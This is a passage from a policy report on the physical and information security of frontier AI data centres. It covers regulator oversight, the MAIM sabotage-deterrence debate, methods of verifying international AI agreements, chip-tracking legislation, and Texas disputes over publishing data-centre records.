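The public summary names the company but not the site. It shows whether the company kept its promise and gives an attacker little to use, because the fault has been fixed. If the repair had taken 90 days, the summary would show that the company had missed its own deadline by 60 days. Readers would still have to trust the regulator's judgement of what counts as serious.

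The regulator needs more than the summary to make that judgement. A tester who gets into the lobby and one who gets into the room holding the model weights have both found a failure of access control, but only the second failure needs an urgent response. The regulator could also compare the full report with other companies' reports and warn any company that relied on the same faulty equipment.

Much less would happen under the current laws. In California, the company would not have to report the test as an incident, because nobody was hurt. It would violate its own framework by missing the 30-day deadline and could face a penalty, but only if the attorney general found out, perhaps from an employee. New York will have the same gap, and its 72-hour deadline would not apply. In the EU, the AI Office could ask for the test results and fine the company for a misleading answer, but the office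 would not have to tell the public what it learned.

### Capture, scarce experts and another copy to steal

The overseer may come to side with the company. Officials depend on the company for information and may hope to work there later, and secrecy hides any leniency from people who might object. Regulators of nuclear and chemical plants have faced similar pressures.

Supporters answer that good design can make leniency harder to hide. A company should not choose its own auditor, and auditors should change every few years. Officials could publish how many faults they found at each company, so that an auditor who never found any would stand out. New York's levy means that a company does not directly pay an auditor it chose, although the office will still get its budget from the few companies it supervises. These measures would help most if another body, such as a court or a legislative committee,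 could occasionally compare a full file with its public summary.

There may also be too few qualified people. In 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Safety covers much more than guarding data centres. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model, provides some support. Regulators compete with AI labs for the same specialists, and vetting them takes time.

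This shortage is more manageable because there are few frontier companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects regulators to concentrate on the world's five to ten biggest companies. A team of a few dozen could visit each of them several times a year, especially if intelligence agencies lent it experts. The team could not also inspect every shared building where those companies rent space, so it would have to start with the sites that hold unreleased weights.

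An overseer who keeps the security plans of every leading lab becomes an attractive target. RAND's list of breaches at US intelligence agencies suggests that a regulator's files would not be safe from a capable state. SB 53 avoids the problem by leaving the unredacted documents with the company, but then no overseer routinely reads them.

Overseers could read the plans at the company's offices and take away only their findings. They could also check the weights on site, so they would not need a copy. The regulator could split the work so that no single inspector knew the whole defence, and delete the details of a fault after the company had repaired it.

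Some of these safeguards work against one another. Adding overseers makes capture less likely but increases the number of people who could leak or sell what they know. Requiring inspectors to read documents on site reduces the risk of theft but gives the company more control over what they see. Inspectors would therefore need the right to arrive unannounced, choose which files to open and speak to staff without a manager in the room.

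## The case for letting rival states inspect

A regulator in California or Brussels may reassure people at home, but few officials in Beijing would take its word that an American lab was keeping to an agreement, and Americans would be just as sceptical of a Chinese regulator. Given this distrust, supporters of inspection between rival states argue that a government that can't check what a rival is building has to assume the worst, which gives it a reason to steal the rival's models, sabotage its data centres or bomb them. They argue that inspection would give it less reason to do so, and that some openness would therefore help protect the sites.

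### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known argument of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of it might dominate all the others, and one that lost control of it might endanger them all. In either case, rivals would want to stop the project before it was finished.

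The three authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state considering an aggressive bid for dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it would hold back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage could escalate, from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres or the chip supply chain. It treats this standoff as a possible default that states might drift into without an agreement.

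MAIM requires a state to act while a rival's project is unfinished and its purpose is open to doubt, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Each side therefore needs good information about the other's work. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, so they would not have to rely on spies alone. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. They also suggest that inspections could avoid exposing a lab's code if AI systems examined it on site and reported only whether the project complied with the agreed limits.

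Letting rival states inspect AI facilities conflicts with the aim of guarding them like intelligence sites. A data centre that met SL5 would keep out foreign spies, including those who might have told their government that nothing alarming was happening there. Stronger security makes theft less likely, but without inspections it could make a nervous rival more willing to strike.

### Doubts about the threat

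AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China can't watch each other's frontier work closely enough for MAIM to be stable. One of them might miss the signs of a breakthrough and let the other achieve dominance, or mistake normal activity for a threat and attack unnecessarily. From outside, a data hall used to train a dangerous model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions.

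*Refining MAIM* looks at what would have to change for the threat to deter anyone. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Plans to stop dangerous projects by force depend on rivals detecting some level of progress and interrupting it in time. Rivals might be unable to do so if the last steps came quickly or through better software instead of new buildings.

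Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The strikes of 2026 give this view some support. Yandex says Ukraine put the company's supercomputers out of use but did not destroy them. Sabotage may therefore only delay a project, and a state that bombed a nuclear-armed rival's data centres would risk war for that delay.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. They expect governments to threaten sabotage in any case, and want to make those threats less likely to end in attacks. This is a fair answer to critics who would prefer a world without such threats, but it doesn't help anyone tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. Inspections could help with that. The case for inspection also doesn't depend on MAIM, because two governments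 that agreed to limit AI for some other reason would need inspections just as much.

### Five ways to check

Inspectors can check on a rival's computing in several ways. The table starts with the least intrusive, which don't require them to enter the country. Its last column follows the judgements in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based partly on 18 interviews with experts.

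| Method | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large sites are and roughly how much power they can use | The work inside, and small or disguised sites | In use |
| Chip register and remote location checks | Who holds each chip and roughly where it is | What the chip is doing | A register needs mainly agreement, while remote checks need chips that resist tampering |
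| Gate monitoring | What hardware enters and leaves | The layout of the site and the work inside | Possible now, if the host agrees |
| Counting chips in the hall | Whether the declared chips are there | Software, data and weights | Possible now, if the host agrees |
| Tamper-evident devices | Whether the chips are doing the declared work | Code, data and weights, if the device works as designed | Mostly years of research away |

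Anyone can already map the largest sites from satellite images, but Baker and colleagues treat these images only as a supplement to stronger checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so a state could split a forbidden project among sites too small to attract notice.

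Chips are also easier to track than most weapons materials because so few companies make them. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each item that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. The paper proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number, recording each change of owner and auditing owners at random. Countries could import the chips only if an international agency had certified their rules on frontier AI. This condition would put less pressure on a country that makes its own chips.

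### How a chip can prove where it is

In a remote location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Servers in other places can narrow the area. Slow connections can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer.

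The method's weak point is the key, because a smuggler who extracted it from the chip could put it in another device near the server, and that device would answer while the chip was in another country. If the key were well protected, the method would appeal to both sides, since it might reveal only a chip's general location and nobody would have to enter the building.

### Watching the gate

Nuclear treaties provide a model for gate monitoring. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States stationed up to 30 inspectors at a time at a missile factory in Votkinsk, in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had the same right at a plant in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike.

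The Americans could check any departing vehicle big enough to carry a missile stage, and they could X-ray part of a missile inside its canister to see which type it was. They had no right to tour the production lines. The monitoring lasted 13 years, as the treaty specified.

Inspectors at a data centre's gate would log the servers going in and check that every chip leaving was recorded. Security cameras could handle much of the monitoring. The inspectors would learn how much hardware the site held, but not what it was for. Chips are far easier to hide than missiles, so the inspectors would have to search bags as well as lorries. But moving a large training run elsewhere would mean smuggling out thousands of chips, which would give the inspectors many chances to notice.

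### Counting a sample

A gate log is only useful if the first count was right, so inspectors also have to go into the hall. They don't need to look at every chip. Suppose the register lists 100,000 chips and 1% of them, or 1,000, are missing. An inspector picks 300 entries from the register at random and asks to see those chips. Each has a 99% chance of being there, so the chance that all 300 are there is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, which is about 0.049. The inspector therefore finds at least one gap about 95% of the time:

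1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951

This result depends heavily on the share of chips that are missing and hardly at all on the size of the hall. If only 0.1% were missing, an inspector who checked 300 chips would find a gap just 26% of the time, and would need to check about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

At very large sites, even a small percentage matters. One per cent of Colossus 2 is equivalent to 15,000 H100s. If the site consisted of 1.5 million H100s, an inspector would have to check about 4,500 of them, still only 0.3%, to have a 95% chance of noticing that 1,000 were missing. Return visits also help, because an operator missing 1% of its chips would pass two separate checks of 300 chips only about once in 400 attempts.

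The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses which chips to check and that the operator can't move any during the check. Each chip should also prove its identity with its secret key, since anyone can copy a label. Even a perfect count would not reveal chips that were never in the register. Finding those depends on watching the factories that make them.

Counting brings foreign inspectors close to the machines that hold the weights. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem through managed access. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can request a "challenge inspection" at short notice. The host may then remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals, and let inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering them all.

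A data centre could use much the same rules as the Chemical Weapons Convention. It could cover its screens and cabling and escort inspectors only to the racks they had picked. It is hard to know how well this would work between hostile states, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A full count of the chips doesn't show whether they are training a forbidden model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way to check this, called "compute accounting". The operator keeps a log of every job, and the inspectors re-run parts of some jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a large training run.

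In 30 days, 100,000 H100s provide 72 million chip-hours. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the total is about 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law. If inspectors verified 95% of the hours, the other 5% would be enough for only a twentieth of a training run that size. But after 20 months the unverified hours would add up to a whole run, so the inspectors would have to keep a running total across all the country's sites.

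An operator could lie in its log, so Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check it:

- Features built into the chips could record what they do. This would give the clearest view, but both sides would have to trust the chips' makers, and owners might have to replace insecure chips.
- Network taps could copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work. Some versions would fit existing chips, while the strongest would need redesigned hardware around them.
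- Sensors could measure power use or other physical signs of activity, to check that the declared jobs account for all the work done.

The devices would need protection from the operator. One design puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test a version of this in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

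A simpler approach is to make large training runs impractical. Operators could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A finished model could still answer questions in text, but training would be very inefficient. This would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

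*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes such limits alongside tamper-proof cameras and continuous on-site checks. If the checks were inadequate, operators would have to switch off the chips, and inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off. The draft cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance to supplement its nuclear inspections.

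Staff could also reveal violations. Baker and colleagues also propose interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work, which need little new technology and could start soonest. How well these methods would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. In a state that treats such disclosures as treason, few may be willing to talk.

### Answers without the design

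Records of a lab's computing could be as valuable to a thief as the code itself, so an inspector should ideally learn only whether the lab has complied. Nuclear scientists have worked on the same problem with warheads, whose radiation can reveal how they are built. One solution is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures the radiation, compares it with an agreed standard and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

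In 2014, researchers proposed a way to verify a warhead without recording its secret design. Before the test, the host loads the detectors with the exact opposite of the pattern that a genuine warhead would produce. If the warhead is genuine, the two patterns add up to a uniform reading, which contains no information about its design, while a substitute produces an uneven reading. Laboratories have tested such methods, but no treaty has yet used them to confirm that an object is a warhead.

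For AI, a jointly trusted computer could re-run part of a declared job and report only whether the result matched the log. This yes-or-no answer would be harder to trust than one from the warhead methods, which compare a single object with a fixed standard. A data centre runs many different jobs, and its operator could write code designed to look innocent.

### Inspectors as spies, sensors as ways in

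Opponents of foreign inspection can point to Iraq, where American spies worked under cover on the United Nations weapons inspection teams, as US officials acknowledged in 1999. An inspector in a server hall could memorise the guards' routine or leave a listening device behind. A tap on the cables between AI chips would be even more useful to a thief. Under the SL5 draft, only code that the company has tested and signed may run beside the weights, so making an exception for a rival's equipment would be odd.

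Supporters reply that neither side should have to trust equipment it has not examined. The two governments could agree on a design and build several identical devices. Each would pick some at random to take apart, and they would install one of the rest. Baker and colleagues also propose strict limits on what the devices can do, and would monitor only large projects, those using thousands of chips for months.

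Limiting a device to one yes or no a day also prevents it from leaking a useful part of a model's weights through its permitted output. A hidden transmitter is the greater danger, and taking some of the devices apart and shielding the room help guard against it.

These answers are convincing in principle, but nobody has shown that they work against a capable state. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to evade the technical checks until research makes substantial progress. In the meantime, inspections would have to rely more on people, who would inevitably see things that a good instrument could keep hidden from them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* accepts this tradeoff, arguing that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

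Baker and colleagues warn that verification could slow innovation and concentrate power. Chips that could report a violation might also let someone switch them off remotely, so Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Chip-location laws and China's objections

US legislation on locating chips is more advanced than any plan for mutual inspection. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smuggling to China. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement and would choose the mechanism, which could be a remote location check or an audit at the customer's site.

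Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the act calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random. An owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment out before the auditors arrived and borrow chips to fill the gaps. The auditors would then find nothing wrong, even with a well-chosen sample of 300.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the mandates, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025 the company had announced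 a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills in early December 2026 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). On 8 December a senior House Republican released a defence bill that would require businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The bill takes language from the Chip Security Act, according to *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

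Location checks can't show who is using a chip over the internet. The bill would address this separately by making the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, a former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld.

China objected in July, after reports that the Senate would add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to its defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington accusing the United States of "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". The statement concerned all three bills and did not single out location checks.

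Chinese regulators had raised that issue a year earlier. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors.

The US measures would also be one-sided, because American officials would learn where exported chips were but China would gain no right to check a data centre in Memphis. The technology might still be useful in a later agreement, but China is unlikely to rely on location signals from chips that only Americans have examined.

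## Does publishing facts about a site help attackers?

People who would guard AI facilities like intelligence sites and people who want a public right to know disagree about what attackers need. Withholding a fact protects a site when an attacker needs it and can't get it elsewhere, but mainly keeps it from residents when the attacker can see the same thing from a road or a satellite. Most of the evidence comes from older infrastructure, especially the power grid, because attacks on data centres are recent.

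### Which secrets a defence can rely on

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. The best known, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures a full description of it, as long as the key is secret. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing the whole cipher could take months.

A data centre's operator can change door codes, guard shifts and patrol routes after a leak, but can't move the building. A defence that depends on hiding the location would therefore fail permanently the first time someone found it. Publishing the location could still do harm, and an operator that has prepared for attackers who know it may still prefer that they didn't.

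In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire argued that whether disclosure improves security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. It helps attackers if it reveals a weakness they would have missed, and it helps defenders if it shows them how to fix the weakness or alerts more of them to it. He therefore argued that the computer security experts' slogan "no security through obscurity" and the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" are each right in some circumstances. The table gives Swire's four cases, with examples from data centres.

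| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: the method used to encrypt the weights | Information sharing: a new flaw in a widely used door lock |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: the address of a famous site | Military and intelligence: the guards' shifts |

The value of secrecy also depends on how often an attacker can try. Hackers can probe a firewall thousands of times with little effort or risk and learn from each failure, so a hidden trick in the firewall won't stay hidden for long. A burglar who sets off an unexpected alarm in a server hall may not get a second chance. Secrecy is therefore more useful for the alarms inside a building than for software that anyone can reach over the internet.

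When Swire announced the paper on a security mailing list, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity objected that computer and physical security are too different to compare this way. People know whether someone has stolen their chair, he said, but not whether someone has hacked them. AI companies need both kinds of security, since they guard a building and the weights inside it. A company could keep trusting a secret defence of its weights long after a thief had beaten it, which is a reason to have outsiders test that defence.

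Swire concluded that secrecy suits a military setting, where commanders know who the defenders are and can order them to act. Disclosure does more good when many outsiders need to protect themselves and can't be warned without also informing attackers. Secrecy can work for a data centre's guards, whose employer can brief them privately, but its cloud customers are closer to the outsiders who benefit from disclosure. Customers who lost data in the Gulf strikes would have benefited from knowing how many nearby buildings a single campaign could disable.

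Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes two motives for secrecy, security and competition. A company may hide a fact because a rival could use it, even if an attacker could not. Developers mostly defend their nondisclosure agreements on commercial grounds, so if a company objects to releasing the same facts on security grounds, officials should ask what attack it has in mind.

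### RAND's search of public maps

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, US agencies removed maps and other geographical data from their websites, often in a hurry and with little guidance. In *Mapping the Risks*, a 2004 study for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, RAND examined whether such data would help someone attack a power plant, dam, military base or other important site.

RAND's researchers imagined a series of attacks and worked out what information each would require. They then searched more than 5,000 federal web pages, found 465 programmes and offices that published geographical information, and chose 629 datasets that looked likely to contain sensitive information. For comparison, they collected more than 300 sources outside the federal government, such as companies, universities and local authorities.

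Fewer than 6% of the 629 datasets, or at most 37, looked useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1% were both useful and hard to replace from other sources. RAND considered none of the datasets critical, meaning necessary for an attack to go ahead. According to RAND's press release, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), four databases were both useful and unique, and agencies had already withdrawn all four from public view.

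One of the study's examples was Houchin, an offshore platform in California. A federal agency's website showed its location, but so did a commercial nautical chart and a county map. Removing the federal map would have inconvenienced sailors and planners without hiding the platform.

RAND distinguished between choosing a target and planning an attack on it. Information for choosing a target is abundant, and an attacker who can't find out enough about one site can pick another. Planning is harder because it may require current details of the internal layout, the security routine and the position of vital equipment. Attackers would rather get these details by watching the site or from someone who knows it. RAND advised agencies to look much more closely at any public source that contained such details.

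It made one important exception to its view that publishing locations is mostly harmless. A map can reveal a weak point whose importance an attacker driving past might not recognise, such as a junction on which much of a power grid or telephone network depends.

RAND recommended that officials ask three questions about any dataset. Would it help someone choose a target or plan an attack? Could an attacker get the same information elsewhere without much risk of being caught? If it is useful to an attacker and hard to find elsewhere, would hiding it do more good than harm? Hiding information can do harm because, for example, people who live near a chemical plant or gas pipeline need to know where it is.

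The RAND study is limited evidence about AI data centres. Its researchers used imagined attacks and attackers' past preferences to judge what information attackers would want, and they left out what someone might learn by combining sources. They also did the work before free satellite images were easy to find online. Those images have made most locations even less secret, but they have also made it easier to combine sources. RAND's figures therefore support publishing ordinary locations more strongly than they support publishing every detail about them.

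### The Metcalf attack and the leaked substation study

On the night of 16 April 2013, someone cut telephone cables near the Metcalf electricity substation outside San Jose, California, then fired more than 100 rifle rounds at it. The shots disabled 17 large transformers. The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but the damage cost more than $15 million and repairs took nearly a month.

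Nobody has been convicted, so the source of the attackers' information remains unknown. The substation stands in plain view near a highway, but the cables were underground. In 2015, an official at the Department of Homeland Security said there were signs that an insider had taken part. If so, the attackers' most useful knowledge came from an insider's job rather than from a public record.

Few people outside the industry paid much attention to Metcalf until February 2014, when the *Wall Street Journal* published a detailed account. In it, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US transmission grid, called the attack domestic terrorism. A month later, FERC ordered the industry to write mandatory standards for the physical protection of critical substations. Senators had pressed for action in the meantime, and the publicity probably helped.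 In Swire's terms, the story gave attackers information about a method that had worked, but it also prompted many utilities to improve their defences.

The newspaper's next story, in March 2014, was more controversial. It described a leaked internal FERC analysis, which found that losing nine of the country's 55,000 substations on a hot summer day could cause a coast-to-coast blackout. The leaked material included a list of critical substations. FERC's acting head condemned the story's publication, and the Energy Department's inspector general later concluded that the commission should have protected the material as classified.

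The *Journal* did not print the names of the substations. Readers learned that the grid depended on very few sites, which was all they needed to know to demand better protection. The list would have fallen under RAND's exception, because an attacker couldn't have worked out which nine mattered by looking at them. An AI company or its regulator could likewise publish how many sites depend on a single substation without naming them.

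### How the targets of 2026 were chosen

Iran, Russia and Ukraine have given reasons for striking data centres, but the news accounts don't explain how they found the buildings or decided which to hit first. None of the accounts traces a strike to a permit, a tax record or a public database. All three governments have intelligence services and could have used satellite images, intercepted communications, agents or an online map.

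Data centres are so large that the attackers may not have needed secret information to find them. They have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and those for frontier AI can be far larger. Yandex had also disclosed the location of its three supercomputers in a post on its own blog, which the council's article links to, though Ukraine may never have read it.

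A public map probably saves a little work for a state planning an air strike. It would be more useful to a small group with a few cheap drones and no satellites, but so far the documented strikes on data centres have come from states.

### What satellites and permits already show

Anyone with Epoch AI's maps can rank the sites by size, follow their construction and often tell what cooling equipment they use. Those facts are enough to choose a target. The maps don't show where the model weights are, how the guards work, or whether a building could keep running without a particular cable.

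The maps miss many smaller or less obvious sites, and an extra clue may substantially help an attacker find them. Epoch AI's analysts, for example, needed only the name of a county to find the Amazon sites in Mississippi.

Permits can be much more precise. In testimony to a committee of the Texas House of Representatives, Public Citizen (2026) gave the street address of a data centre that the company Vantage had proposed in San Antonio, and the date of a public hearing about it, which the state environmental agency had just postponed. But the group complained that some developers split a project into phases and seek a "minor source" air permit for only part of it, which lets construction begin without public notice. Residents may therefore have little warning of a site that a satellite could photograph within days of construction starting.

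### The first Texas lawsuit

Texas public-records law normally requires agencies to release the records they hold, but the Texas Homeland Security Act makes a document, or part of one, confidential if it identifies "technical details of particular vulnerabilities" of critical infrastructure to terrorism. An agency that wants to use this exemption must explain to the attorney general's office how it applies.

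The Texas Attorney General's office had often accepted such explanations. In 2019 it allowed the Public Utility Commission, which regulates electricity, to withhold map files and coordinates for power transmission. The next year the commission said that data on transmission lines would show an attacker where to do the most damage, and the office agreed (Texas Attorney General, 2020). The office warned in its ruling that repeating the words of the statute was not enough, but it accepted an explanation only one sentence long.

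In another case that year, the Texas Attorney General (2020) let the commission withhold utilities' emergency plans. The ruling refers to the vulnerabilities "of the city", although the plans belonged to utilities in many parts of the state, which suggests that someone had copied the wording from another case. The plans were a good candidate for secrecy, though, because they described how utilities would respond when something went wrong.

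The next dispute was about cryptocurrency mines, which are data centres that earn digital money by solving mathematical puzzles. A 2023 law required mines with a load above 75 megawatts to register with the commission. The commission refused to give reporters the registered names, locations, owners and power consumption, according to Straight Arrow News, one of the outlets that had asked for them. On 15 May 2025 the attorney general's office largely sided with the reporters. Blake Brennan, the assistant attorney general who had signed the ruling on emergency plans, found that the commission had "failed to demonstrate" that the records met the legal test.

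The commission sued the office in June. It argued that a terrorist could use the locations, sizes and loads of the mines to disrupt the supply of reliable electricity. This differs from the danger of a bomb destroying some computers because it threatens the grid, which has to keep supply and demand in balance from moment to moment. An attacker who switched off enough mines at once might upset that balance. An official at the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had estimated that mines could draw 2,600 megawatts, about as much as the city of Austin.

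Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told Straight Arrow News that the argument had some "credence" because mines now help keep the grid in balance. He still favoured publication, partly because better information makes the electricity market more efficient. Ed Hirs, an energy economist at the University of Houston, called the lawsuit "a ridiculous spectacle". Both pointed out that data on power plants, which are more obviously critical, is already public.

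Two lawyers told Straight Arrow News that agencies often cite terrorism to withhold records. One said the burden of proof was low, and the other warned that the exception could become broad enough to defeat the disclosure rule. The outlet had an interest in the outcome of the lawsuit, which named the reporter who wrote the story. But the 2019 and 2020 rulings support the first lawyer's point about the burden of proof.

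### The second lawsuit and the mosaic argument

The second case concerns a survey of water and energy use that the Texas legislature ordered in 2025. It covers cryptocurrency mines and data centres, including AI facilities. Armando Walle, a Democratic state representative, wrote the budget provision behind it, according to Herndon (2026).

On 5 October 2026 the commission asked a Travis County judge to let it withhold two survey answers: the county where each facility operates and its regional water-planning area. Martinez and Goldenstein (2026) reported in *PUC sues Paxton’s office over release of data center records* that the commission was not asking to keep the whole survey confidential. The commission argues that the two answers become sensitive when combined with others, such as electricity demand and cooling technology. News reports up to early December mentioned no ruling.

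The mosaic argument holds that facts that are harmless on their own become dangerous when combined. US intelligence agencies have used it for decades, and the Supreme Court accepted a version of it in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case about the names of researchers who had worked for the Central Intelligence Agency. The argument is sometimes right. For example, people can estimate the number of chips at a site from its cooling equipment.

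This argument's weakness is that an official can apply it to almost anything. Any fact might fit with another that the official can't name, and a requester can't disprove a combination nobody has described. RAND accepted that attackers might combine scattered information, but said officials should identify the pieces by the specific ways an attacker might use them. In Texas, that would mean saying which answers an attacker would put together, what the attacker would learn from them, and why the same information isn't visible on a map.

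The commission could make a respectable case on those terms. Suppose it removes the operators' names before releasing the survey. A row that lists only "180 megawatts, evaporative cooling, one water supplier" could describe many buildings. If the row also gives the county, and that county has only one large data centre, a reader can match the row to the building. An attacker would then know how that building gets its water and power. Knowing the county could also help someone find a new site, as it did in Mississippi.

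The argument is weaker if the commission releases the names, because an attacker could usually look up where a named company operates. It is also odd to withhold the county while releasing a list of the utilities that serve the site. Many Texas electricity cooperatives serve only a few counties, so the name of a small one may reveal the location nearly as well as the county would, and so could the name of a reservoir or aquifer. To prevent the combination it fears, the commission might have to withhold several more answers or make them less specific, which it has not asked to do.

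The statute's wording is also a problem for the commission, because a county is hardly a technical detail and its name doesn't describe a vulnerability. The commission's best reply is that the law protects parts of documents, so it should cover a part that becomes dangerous when combined with other information. If the court agrees, almost any basic fact in a detailed record could become confidential, and Texas agencies could refuse requests much more easily.

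Hiding these two answers would also harm the public more than hiding most of the others. Texas plans its water supply through 16 regional groups, and none of them can use a statewide total to work out whether its own reservoirs will last through a drought. Naming the region would not give away a building's location, because the average region covers nearly 17,000 square miles, compared with just over 1,000 for the average county.

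### The survey, answer by answer

Some of the facts the survey asks for are much more sensitive than others. The table applies RAND's questions to each fact, assuming that the commission publishes a separate entry for every site.

| Answer in the survey | Can outsiders already find it? | What it adds for an attacker | What it gives the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| County | Usually for large sites, less often for small or new ones | A smaller area to search, or a way to identify an unnamed site | Which communities bear the costs |
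| Water-planning region | Nearly always, if they know the county | Almost nothing more | Whether the region can supply the site in a drought |
| Electricity demand and actual use | Roughly, from cooling equipment and permits | A more accurate ranking of sites by size | How heavily the site uses the grid |
| Projected peak demand | Sometimes, from expansion plans | A guess at which sites will matter most | How much capacity the utility must build |
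| Water consumption | Seldom | Little | The effect on local supplies |
| Water source | Sometimes, from contracts | A possible way to interrupt cooling, if there is only one source | Who else depends on the same water |
| Cooling technology | Often, from satellite images | Some idea of which equipment the site needs | Whether the site saves water by using more power |
| Utilities and infrastructure serving the site | Partly, from images and utility filings | Potentially the most, if it identifies a single vital connection | Who pays for new lines and water mains |

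Water consumption is the easiest item to justify publishing. Outsiders can rarely find it out themselves, an attacker can do little with an annual total, and residents need it to judge the effect on their supply. The last row needs the most caution. The name of the electricity company would tell an attacker little, but a diagram showing that the whole site depends on one substation would reveal the kind of weak point that RAND singled out. The commission could publish the company's name and the cost of new lines but withhold the diagram.

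The first two rows are harder to separate from the rest of the table. If the commission believes that naming a few small counties would reveal unnamed sites, it could merge those counties with their neighbours and publish the county everywhere else. Statistical agencies use similar methods to protect people in small towns. Merging counties this way would answer the commission's strongest argument and preserve most of the information about water.

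Texas officials' more immediate problem is that they don't have the facts themselves. Martinez (2026) reports in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* that fewer than a third of the companies answered the commission's survey. Martin (2026) reported in September, in *There’s No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*, that the state's water planners have no complete list of operators to ask. Governor Greg Abbott has told the Texas Water Development Board to take action against data centres that don't report their water use as required.

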